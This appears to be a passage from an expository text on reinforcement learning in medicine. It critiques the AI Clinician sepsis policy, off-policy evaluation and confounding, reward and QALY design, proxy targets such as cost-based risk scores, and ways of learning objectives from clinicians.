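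The developers tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of doctors' care at 56.9 and the AI policy's at 84.5. The policy would have given less fluid on average and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to choose doses close to its recommendations. The developers concluded that its choices were, on average, reliably better than doctors', but said it needed testing in clinical trials. In their reply to critics, they described it as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses.

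### Judging a policy that nobody has tried

The AI Clinician treated none of those 79,073 patients. Its score comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of care given under a different policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. The usual method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 got drug B and the rest got drug A. To judge a policy that always gives B, an analyst counts each of those 100 patients ten times, so that they stand in for all 1,000. This works well if doctors chose the 100 at random, but they probably didn't.

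Suppose that, whichever drug they get, the mildly ill half of the 1,000 patients have a 10% chance of dying and the severely ill half have a 40% chance. Doctors prefer B for milder cases, so they give it to 90 mildly ill patients and only 10 severely ill ones. Of those given B, nine mildly ill patients and four severely ill ones die. The analyst concludes that always giving B would result in a death rate of 13%, but the true figure is 25%, the same as for A. The estimate is wrong because of confounding. Severity influences both the choice of drug and the outcome, and the analyst mistakes its effect for the drug's.

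If the records include severity, the analyst can correct for it. Each of the 90 mildly ill patients then stands in for about 5.6 people, and each of the 10 severely ill patients for 50. The estimate rises to the correct 25%, but it depends heavily on the ten severely ill patients, and one more death among them would raise it to 30%. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst cannot correct for it, and the result will look just as precise.

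Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula for a series of decisions:

$$\hat V^{\pi_e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*R* is the total reward for patient *n*, and *w* is that patient's weight. At each step, the weight uses the new policy's probability (π with the subscript *e*) of choosing the treatment the patient got, divided by the doctors' probability (subscript *b*) of choosing it. In the example, the new policy always gives B, so its probability is 1, and doctors gave B with a probability of 0.1, so the weight is ten.

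Because the weights are multiplied over a whole stay, a single disagreement between doctor and policy can reduce a patient's weight to zero. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, the chance of their agreeing at all 18 steps would be one in 262,144, so 79,073 patients would probably include no complete match. The AI Clinician's developers therefore evaluated a softened version of their policy, which gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and something else the other 1%, so that a disagreement shrinks a patient's weight without reducing it to zero. They also rescaled the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

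Gottesman and colleagues provide a useful check on such scores. If a share *m* of patients die and the average stay lasts *T* steps, the score should be about 100(1 − 2*m*) times γ to the power *T*, where γ is the discount factor. With the AI Clinician's discount factor and the 14.4-step average stay in its Boston data, the doctors' score of 56.9 implies a death rate of about 17%, and the actual rate in the test hospitals was 16.4%. The AI policy's score of 84.5 implies a death rate of about 1%.

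This arithmetic is rough, since stays in the test hospitals may have been longer or shorter. Taken at face value, it would mean that better doses of two standard treatments could prevent more than nine in ten deaths, in a disease for which new treatments had failed for over a decade. More likely, the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate were going to do well anyway.

### What the critics found

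In 2019 Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that only the healthiest patients get no drugs, so the method overrates a no-drug policy. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

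The first half of this reply concedes the critics' most important point, that off-policy evaluation overrates whatever doctors reserve for healthier patients. The second half shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the policy were as ill as those whose treatment differed.

The developers' other objections were stronger. Jeter's team had not reproduced the original system, because it built its own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. It had also left out the patients for whom the hard question is whether to start a drug. And doubtful advice from its model for a single patient is weak evidence about a different model.

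In one check, the developers used their transition probabilities to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under doctors' usual care. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. The match is close, but it tests the model only on the treatments that doctors usually gave. The AI policy matters only where it recommends something different, and this check doesn't show whether the model is accurate there.

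Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had made a more damaging case months before it appeared. They trained treatment policies on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with death in the records. Almost no very sick patients in the records went untreated, and the algorithm rated an option almost nobody had tried above one with known bad results. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found the same bias against aggressive treatment and reduced it with a technique called subspace learning. Their method also offers several reasonable options instead of a single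 recommendation, and identifies treatments that were rare in the records.

The AI Clinician is partly protected against this because its developers excluded treatments that doctors had rarely tried. But in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment no more than 5% of the time.

Limiting the available actions can also distort the policy a system learns. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

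They also found that learned policies could depend on arbitrary technical choices. They sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. These policies were deliberately simple, but if a patient's dose depends on the computer's random numbers, the records weren't enough to establish what that dose should be.

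Their scores were just as unstable, with some estimates falling far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One method rated a learned policy above the doctors, but it relied partly on a model whose predictions were too optimistic. The advantage disappeared under a method that used no such model.

Researchers can't measure an evaluation's error from real records, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared under the new policy. With simulated patients, they can try the policy and compare the results with the evaluation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag hid simulated sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Off-policy evaluation rated the resulting policy highly, but the policy did badly when the researchers used it on simulated patients. The hidden facts had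 the same effect as unrecorded severity in the example of drug B. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick have since built a standard set of simulated treatment problems for comparing learning and evaluation methods.

### Problems with the clock

Dividing time into four-hour steps creates a less obvious error. Suppose that a man's blood pressure is low at noon, his doctor starts a vasopressor at one o'clock, and by three his pressure is normal. The AI Clinician's data for noon to four o'clock pair his average blood pressure over those four hours with the highest dose he got during them. That average includes the effect of the treatment that the system is supposed to choose, and it can't be known at noon, when someone has to make the decision.

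*Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Shengpu Tang and colleagues, is about such temporal misalignment in sepsis research. Pairing each state with the treatment given in the next step would correct the misalignment, but with four-hour steps the system would then use old information about a patient who can deteriorate in minutes. The AI Clinician's developers acknowledged a related problem. Their data recorded laboratory results at the time the blood was drawn, so the system sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for.

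Shorter steps reduce the damage. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared several lengths and found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. The pattern changed with how the learning was set up, though, so no single length is correct. Komorowski and colleagues had already conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and explained it as a compromise with the available data.

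Any fixed time step has another drawback, because doctors don't make decisions at regular intervals. They may leave a stable patient alone for hours and reassess a deteriorating one every few minutes. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from 2026, found that policies trained on evenly spaced data adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies. Standard retrospective evaluation didn't detect this weakness when the test data had the same even spacing. A hospital could therefore run every recommended check on such a policy, get excellent results, and begin a trial of an unsafe policy.

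### Why OVISS is not a trial result

OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in 2025, is a more careful study of a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the records of more than 14,000 patients to find the best time to start it. They estimated that following the learned policy would reduce the odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean that about 26% die instead.

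Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies. They praise its many sensitivity checks and its validation on three independent sets of records. But no doctor used the policy to treat patients. The odds ratio compares the deaths that happened with an off-policy evaluation's projection of the deaths that would have happened under the policy. Its narrow confidence interval does not protect against confounding, because the interval accounts only for chance, and a larger sample only makes a confounded estimate more precise.

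The records used in OVISS left out several things that affect both treatment and survival, such as which antibiotics patients got and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Murray and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the entire benefit if it were associated with a 46% difference in both the use of vasopressin and the risk of death. Prompt, correct antibiotics could plausibly be such a factor, because a hospital that gives antibiotics quickly may well give vasopressin quickly too.

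The study also compared its policy with simple rules that start vasopressin late. One of them waits until the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but according to guidelines, some doctors add vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5. Beating a late rule doesn't show that the policy would beat a good simple rule. The reward also combined a penalty for death with small bonuses for events such as a lower norepinephrine dose, so enough bonuses could outweigh a death.

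In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the pooled relative risk of death is 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with a small benefit or none. These trials tested the drugs and not the learned timing, which later analyses of one trial suggest may matter, so they don't refute OVISS. They do make a large benefit surprising. To settle the question, hospitals would have to randomise patients between usual care and care guided by the policy, then compare deaths. Randomisation would balance the two groups on antibiotics, severity and everything else, recorded or not.

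### When predictions change the records

Once doctors start using the system, the records begin to include decisions that it influenced. As the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues showed, a hospital can withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and their deaths then make the model look accurate.

In intensive care, withdrawing life support could produce an extreme version of the same effect. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of survival. Doctors judge further treatment futile and stop it for all of them, and all 100 die, including ten who would have lived if treatment had continued. In the records, nobody in this condition survives, so a new model trained on them will predict a survival chance of zero, and doctors will have even less reason to continue treatment next time.

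To avoid learning from such cases, the AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose doctors had apparently stopped trying to keep them alive. They had to infer this from the data, by looking for patients whose vasopressors had been stopped and who died within a day of the end of the record. Patients whose doctors quietly did a little less than usual would have stayed in the dataset.

The effect can also build up across a population. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that giving a group of patients fewer resources can make care appear less beneficial for them, which then seems to justify giving them even less. A hospital could guard against this by hiding the prediction from doctors for a random sample of patients, where ethical, so that it always has some records that the model hasn't influenced.

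### From records to the bedside

Zhao's review, published in September 2026, proposes six successive levels of evidence that a learned policy should meet before hospitals trust it. The table compares these levels with the evidence the AI Clinician's developers have offered.

| Rung | Question | The AI Clinician's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem reflect the real clinical decision? | A reward based on survival, but coarse four-hour steps |
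| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Rarely used treatments excluded, but confounding still possible |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | An estimated score of 84.5, against 56.9 for doctors |
| Stress testing | Does it still work when conditions change? | Records from 128 other intensive care units |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | A test with off-duty doctors, then a bedside feasibility study |
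| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Relevant only once hospitals use it |

According to Zhao, most published work relies on the weaker kinds of evidence. Studies of acute care typically learn from one or two intensive care databases and compare estimated scores. Apps that encourage healthy behaviour have more often been evaluated in randomised tests. Some of these tests randomise each message, so the same person can receive a prompt one day and none the next. Researchers can do this because an unhelpful reminder to go for a walk does little harm. But these tests often measure whether people respond to the prompt, which is a weak proxy for whether they stay healthier.

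The ladder is one researcher's proposal, and it is more useful as a checklist than as a strict sequence. A good randomised trial can show that a policy saves lives even if the records it was learned from were badly confounded, because randomisation creates a new, fair comparison. The lower rungs matter mainly because they help researchers decide which policies are safe enough to try on patients, which is a good reason to require them for a policy that adjusts doses in septic shock.

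Zhao also points out that the further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested. This is a serious problem for any system intended to improve on doctors. A policy close to what doctors already do is easy to evaluate but has little to offer, while a very different one might save many more lives, but few patients in the records were treated in ways that would show whether it does. Better algorithms can make a system more cautious about unfamiliar treatments, but they can't make up for the lack of data on patients who received them.

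The AI Clinician's developers have begun testing it with doctors. The trial registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2023), describes two stages. In the first, off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for batches of patient data with the names removed. In the second, which began in February 2023, the system was to run in real time on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. Doctors would see its recommended doses and say whether they seemed appropriate, too high or too low, and whether the advice would change their prescription.

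They would also say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the recommended dose automatically. Their answers could identify plainly dangerous recommendations, but couldn't show whether patients do better, because the study had no comparison group and planned for only 64 participants. The study also shares a limitation with Utah's prescribing pilots, because a dose that is better than usual practice may look wrong to a doctor who follows usual practice.

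A system can learn to manage diabetes more easily than sepsis. Gottesman and colleagues observe that a system managing glucose can receive a reward at every step, depending on whether the level is in range, while a sepsis policy receives one only when the patient dies or recovers, after as many as 20 decisions. A short trial can therefore reveal a bad insulin policy, and the trial of automated pumps could have done so within weeks. A sepsis trial needs enough patients to detect a difference in deaths, which can mean thousands.

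### Training a language model to plan cancer treatment

Some researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, which can read a patient's history without sorting it into 750 states. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose the first treatment for people with colon cancer. They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and set aside the records of 142 for the final test.

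The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient. It then requests further details, such as the stage of the tumour or the results of genetic tests, and has to recommend a treatment within a fixed number of turns. A second language model acts as judge and compares the whole attempt with what the patient's own oncologist did and why. It gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning, and the reward is

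$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{treatment}} + r_{\text{reasoning}}}{15} - 0.2\,p - 0.4\,c$$

where *p* is 1 if the model makes a formatting error and *c* is 1 if it runs out of turns without a recommendation. For each patient the model makes several attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely in future.

Training raised the model's average reward from 0.34 to 0.61. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model from OpenAI that was not trained on this task, scored 0.51. On 34 of the test cases, the trained model averaged 0.60 and four oncologists averaged 0.57. Chen and colleagues call this comparison suggestive, given the small number of cases. They also trained each version of the model only once.

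The oncologists' results are better evidence about the reward than about the model. The four specialists averaged 2.9 points out of five for their choice of treatment, and the trained model averaged 3.4. Several treatments were probably reasonable for many of these patients, and the judge probably gave most credit to the one that a colleague had happened to choose. That is a more likely explanation for the specialists' low score than a lack of skill. The model could learn the habits of that hospital's oncologists from 665 of its patients.

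The training environment also doesn't simulate how patients respond to treatment, including side effects and relapses, so a recommendation can't earn a higher reward by helping the patient live longer. Chen and colleagues therefore avoid most of the problems with confounding, because they don't claim to know which treatment works best. But a model with a perfect score would only have reproduced the decisions it was trained on, including the mistakes. To reward the model for patients' survival, they would have to estimate how each patient would have done on a treatment that the patient never received. Confounding could bias those estimates, because the oncologists whose records they use, like the doctors treating sepsis, chose stronger treatment for some patients than for others.

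## What should the system maximise, and who chooses?

A system that learns from patients' outcomes needs a definition of a good outcome, and sensible definitions can favour different treatments for the same person. Suppose a woman with heart disease can have surgery or take medication. Surgery kills 10% of patients like her, and the survivors live 10 years at a quality of life of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Medication kills nobody, and patients who take it live 8 years at a quality of life of 0.85.

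| Objective | Surgery | Medication | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients alive after 30 days | 90% | 100% | Medication |
| Average life years | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 8.0 | Surgery |
| Average QALYs | 0.9 × 10 × 0.7 = 6.3 | 8 × 0.85 = 6.8 | Medication |

The facts are the same in every row. Thirty-day survival leaves out everything after day 30. If the hospital counted survivors at nine years, surgery would score 90% and the alternative 0%. Counting life years gives a year in constant pain the same value as a healthy one. QALYs correct for this, but the answer depends on the quality weights. If survivors of surgery had a quality of 0.76 instead of 0.7, surgery would score slightly higher, so somebody has to measure quality of life to within a few hundredths.

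### Where QALY weights come from

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways of measuring these weights. The simplest is a rating scale, on which a person marks her health somewhere between death and perfect health. This is quick, but she doesn't have to give anything up, so her mark may not show what she would sacrifice to get better.

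In the time trade-off method, an interviewer asks how many years in good health the patient would accept in place of a longer time in her present state. If 8.5 healthy years seem as good to her as 10 years with her symptoms, the weight for her present state is 0.85. In the standard gamble, she chooses between staying as she is and an imaginary treatment that restores her health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies *p* until she has no preference, and that value of *p* is the weight. If she would accept a 15% risk of death but no more, the weight is again 0.85.

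The two methods can give different weights. A woman who is terrified of dying on the operating table might refuse any gamble with more than a 5% risk of death, which gives a weight of 0.95, yet be willing to give up a year and a half at the end of her life. The wording of the questions also affects the answers.

Interviewing every patient takes too long, so health systems mostly use questionnaires. One of the most common, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Each combination of answers has a weight that represents how good or bad that state of health is. These weights come from a separate survey, usually of the general public, and not from the patient who fills in the questionnaire.

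### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose two people will die without a treatment that would give each of them 10 more years. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is a woman who uses a wheelchair and whose condition has a weight of 0.6 in the public survey. Treating the first produces 10 QALYs and treating the second produces 6, so a system that maximises QALYs and has only one dose would let the disabled woman die. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in the 1980s, because she already has the disability and now loses the treatment because of it. People who have never been disabled also tend to think disability is worse than disabled people report. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an American federal agency, called for a ban on QALYs in public insurance programmes.

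Defenders reply that quality weights often help disabled people. Without them, a treatment that relieves pain or restores movement but doesn't lengthen life would count for nothing, and people in poor health have the most to gain from such treatments. Health agencies also use QALYs mainly to compare treatments, and rarely to choose between named patients. The defence is a good argument for measuring quality somehow, but it doesn't settle the case of the two people who need the same dose. Some health economists therefore give every added year of life the same weight, whoever lives it, and count improvements in quality separately. But a treatment that adds a year of severe suffering then scores as well as one that adds a year of good health.

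The problem remains even when a system only compares treatments for one patient. If a new technique made the heart operation perfectly safe, surgery would give the woman 10 years at 0.7, or 7.0 QALYs, and beat medication's 6.8. If she also had an unrelated disability that took 0.4 off her quality weight under either treatment, surgery would fall to 3.0 QALYs and medication only to 3.6. The system would then recommend medication, although her disability has nothing to do with her heart and she may want the two extra years from surgery as much as anyone. EQ-5D weights mostly work by this kind of subtraction. Before delegating any decision to a system that maximises QALYs, a hospital should check whether changing only a patient's disability changes the system's recommendations.

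### What other objectives leave out

Patient-reported function covers what patients notice, such as whether they can climb the stairs or go back to work. But it leaves out patients who die, so if surgery kills the frailest people, average function among those who reply can rise. Correcting for this means deciding what score a death should get. Patients also adapt, so a better score may reflect either recovery or lower expectations.

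A composite outcome combines several events, such as death, stroke and hospital readmission. If each event counts equally, avoiding ten readmissions is worth more than avoiding nine deaths. Somebody has to choose the weights if the events are to count differently.

Cost matters because money spent on one patient can't help another. But minimising cost would be a bad objective by itself, since a patient who dies early or never gets an appointment is often the cheapest. Other convenient measures have similar faults. Zhao points out that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that rewarding patients for taking their drugs ignores whether the drugs help.

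Even a reward based only on death requires a decision about how long to keep counting deaths. The AI Clinician's developers counted those within 90 days of admission. In *MEDR*, a study of reward design in intensive care, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) chose to count only deaths before discharge from the unit for the standard rewards in their comparison. They argue that a system should be judged only on outcomes within its control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge might teach it that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. This argument isn't very convincing. Later deaths unrelated to intensive care mostly add noise, which a larger dataset can average out, and the system ought to learn from later deaths that result from the treatment. The shorter definition also counts a patient who dies on the ward the day after leaving intensive care as a complete success.

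### How small changes in a reward change the treatment

In the original example, where surgery kills 10% of patients, suppose a developer gives one point for each year of life and subtracts *k* points for a death within 30 days. Surgery then has an expected reward of 9.0 − 0.1*k*, and medication has 8.0. The system chooses the higher score, however small the difference. If *k* is 9, surgery scores 8.1 and the system operates on every patient like her. If *k* is 11, surgery scores 7.9 and it operates on none of them. No trial could show whether 9 or 11 is the right value for *k*.

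Learned policies can be just as sensitive. Xu and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that small changes in reward weights can cause profound changes in the policy, and that developers of clinical systems mostly choose the weights ad hoc. Their own solution is to have a language model write candidate reward functions for a specific disease, then select among them with numerical tests. Each candidate has the form

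$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda\,C(a)$$

where Φ is a score for how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values, *C* is the amount of treatment, and λ is the price that the reward puts on treatment. The first two terms reward improvement from one step to the next. Ignoring the discount factor γ, suppose that an extra dose raises the health score by 0.3 and counts as one unit of treatment. The reward is +0.1 if λ is 0.2 and −0.1 if λ is 0.4, so doubling the price turns a recommended dose into one to avoid.

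A language model can write this formula faster than a committee of doctors, but its choice of λ is still a judgement about how much treatment an improvement justifies. The resulting policies scored 60% to 77% higher than doctors' care on three tasks (sepsis, ventilation and dialysis). Those scores come from off-policy evaluation, so they don't show that patients would do better. The health score is also a proxy, since a patient with excellent blood pressure can still die.

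To isolate the effect of the reward, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained sepsis policies with the same algorithm and settings under several different rewards. Policies trained with a reward based on the overall course of recovery were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. Their estimated mortality was about the same as that of policies trained on outcomes such as death. A reward that counts only deaths would therefore score these policies about equally, even though patients would probably prefer to avoid an extra week on a ventilator.

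Zhao argues that varying the reward should be one of a study's main analyses. If small changes produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the objective, not the best treatment. The test requires few resources and puts no patient at risk, so researchers have little excuse for omitting it. But it can't reveal when every version of the reward leaves out the same thing, such as pain.

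### Penalties and constraints

Some treatments should be off limits to an automated system, such as isotretinoin for a pregnant patient. If developers only attach a very large penalty to the harm, the system will still prescribe the treatment when its expected benefit is greater than the expected penalty. For example, a system might lose 1,000 points whenever a patient has a severe allergic reaction. If penicillin has a 1% chance of causing one in a man with a recorded allergy, the expected loss is 10 points, so the system will prescribe penicillin whenever the drug's expected benefit is more than 10 points.

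For this reason Zhao argues that developers shouldn't represent absolute exclusions only as large negative rewards, since optimisation can trade them away. A constraint removes the treatment before the system compares the options:

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x) \notin F(x) \ \text{for every patient } x$$

Here *V* is again the policy's average benefit, and *F*(*x*) is the set of treatments forbidden for a patient with characteristics *x*. The policy can never give the man penicillin, however large the expected benefit.

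Many published methods use a weaker constraint that only limits average harm, for example to one severe reaction per 1,000 patients. A system can meet that limit even if all the reactions occur in one kind of patient. Xu and colleagues compare their formula to a constrained problem, but a fixed λ weighs harm against improvement without limiting it, so the system will allow more harm whenever the improvement is large enough.

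Absolute rules can block the best treatment. Penicillin is occasionally by far the best drug for a dangerous infection, and specialists then give it even to an allergic patient, in small, carefully supervised steps. A strict constraint would prevent this. Escalation solves most of this problem, because the system can leave the choice to a doctor, who is allowed to prescribe the drug. However, no constraint helps if the record is wrong, for example because it omits an allergy or a pregnancy.

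### When a proxy replaces the goal

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and easier appointments to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were for the patients with the greatest need, but medical records don't measure need directly, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health at a large teaching hospital.

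The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their need for care. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

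Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because cost was the wrong target. The researchers worked with the developer to retrain the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Recorded illness is also an imperfect proxy for need, since people who rarely see a doctor receive few diagnoses, but it tracks need much more closely than past spending does.

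A proxy can also fail because people respond to it. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, including figures for individual surgeons. The states adjusted these rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could often see risks that the adjustment missed. A surgeon worried about her published death rate could lower it by turning away patients with those risks.

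*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the report cards appeared. Afterwards, the patients who received bypasses in the two states were healthier relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Surgeons also did more bypasses overall. Costs rose and sicker heart attack patients did worse, so the researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients on balance, at least in the short run.

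Other evidence is more favourable. New York's health department and its collaborators reported that risk-adjusted deaths after bypass fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Some of that fall could be due to avoiding high-risk patients or recording their risks more thoroughly. But Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among elderly bypass patients fell faster in New York than nationally, and they saw no sign that more of these patients were leaving the state for surgery. However, in a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, most Pennsylvania cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for their sickest patients.

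Dranove and colleagues' study followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, which is a great advantage because surgeons couldn't improve the results by refusing to operate. Its weakness is the assumption that the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest of the country. Some surgeons probably did avoid sick patients, but it is uncertain whether report cards did more harm than good.

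An automated system would have the same incentive if its reward counted deaths only among the patients it selects for surgery. It could score well by rejecting the 80-year-old man with the aneurysm, whether or not repair would help him. The obvious remedy is to count outcomes for everyone referred, including the patients the system declines.

### Learning the objective from doctors' behaviour

Some researchers hope to infer the objective from doctors' decisions instead of writing it themselves. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function under which the recorded treatments would have been the best choices. For example, if doctors regularly accept lower blood pressure to avoid a high dose of a drug, the method estimates how much weight they give to avoiding high doses.

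This works only if doctors' choices are nearly optimal, and Tan and colleagues say they often aren't, because expertise and local protocols vary. A hospital that sends patients home early because it has run out of beds would appear to value early discharge. Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every treatment equally good, so it fits whatever the doctors did, and researchers need further assumptions to rule it out. Like training software to agree with doctors, the method is least useful where current practice needs to improve.

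### Learning it from comparisons of patients

People often find it easier to say which of two results is better than to give each a number. Tan and colleagues used such comparisons to build their sepsis reward. They had a language model read doctors' discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5 and rated how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment, so that uninformative ones counted for less.

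The researchers then trained a neural network to give a reward *r* to every combination of a patient's condition and treatment, with higher totals for the patients with higher scores. They started from a standard formula for the probability that patient *i*'s course is better than patient *j*'s:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

The probability is 50% if two patients' totals are equal and about 73% if the first patient's total is one point higher. Training adjusts the individual rewards until the totals mostly rank the patients in the same order as the language model did.

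The method assumes that discharge summaries describe patients' care fairly and that the model scores them as a good clinician would. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries to check the model's scores. A harder problem is that the summaries record outcomes but not whether the treatment caused them, so confounding by severity can distort this reward as it distorted earlier sepsis policies.

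The scoring instructions still contain the researchers' value judgements. A patient who dies after a rapid and possibly preventable decline scores 1, and one who dies after a long illness despite treatment scores 2. This makes sense as a judgement of the care, but many patients would rather die quickly than slowly. The scale also puts the same distance between a prolonged death and survival with severe complications (2 and 3) as between partial and good recovery (4 and 5). These choices may be defensible, but they define benefit as much as any QALY weight does.

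### Learning it from clinicians' overrides

A third approach is to learn from cases where clinicians reject or change the software's advice. One review found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that each override expresses an expert's judgement that another action was better, whereas hospitals usually regard overrides as a fault in the alerts or the doctors.

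Suppose that the software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission, for a patient with heart failure. Singh and colleagues describe five reasons why a clinician might refuse:

- She knows something that isn't in the record, for example that the patient doesn't take his tablets.
- She has the same information and disagrees.
- She agrees but has no time to explain the drug today.
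- Her clinic requires a cardiologist to approve it.
- She has never started this drug herself and refers the patient to be safe.

Only the second is straightforward evidence that the recommendation was wrong. If 35 of 50 family doctors refuse because they lack experience with the drug, a system that treats every refusal as disagreement will stop recommending a treatment that works. The proposed remedy is to estimate each clinician's capability, κ, and give more weight to the choices of capable ones:

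$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]\big)$$

Here *r* is the recommended action, *a*′ is what the clinician did instead, *R* is the value of each action, and σ converts the difference in value into a probability. β grows with the clinician's capability, so an experienced doctor's choices are stronger evidence of which action is better.

This assumes the system can work out why each clinician disagreed, but clinicians don't label their reasons. It could easily mistake justified disagreement for incompetence, and then discount the doctors who noticed its errors. Accepting advice isn't reliable evidence either, because some clinicians accept almost everything. Altitude, the company behind the proposal, says it developed the method in a working clinical service, but it has not yet published the validation.

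The letter *c* stands for context, which includes the contract under which the clinic gets paid, so the best action for the same patient can depend on who is paying. Singh and colleagues consider this realistic because a clinic paid for each visit has a reason to refer, while one paid for good results has a reason to treat. They conclude that the system should learn in clinics that earn more when patients do better. That is sensible if the contract measures the right results, but it gives whoever writes the contract a say in what the system maximises.

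### The growth-hormone case

Yu and colleagues show how easily one of the people who choose a system's goals can change its recommendation. They describe a 14-year-old boy whose height is at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten boys his age are taller. His growth hormone peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. A normal peak is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. His short stature has no known genetic cause, and his bones aren't developing late. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and would add perhaps 2 cm to his height or nothing.

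The researchers gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to answer as the boy's doctor, as his insurer and as his parents. As the doctor, it recommended growth hormone. As the insurer, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025).

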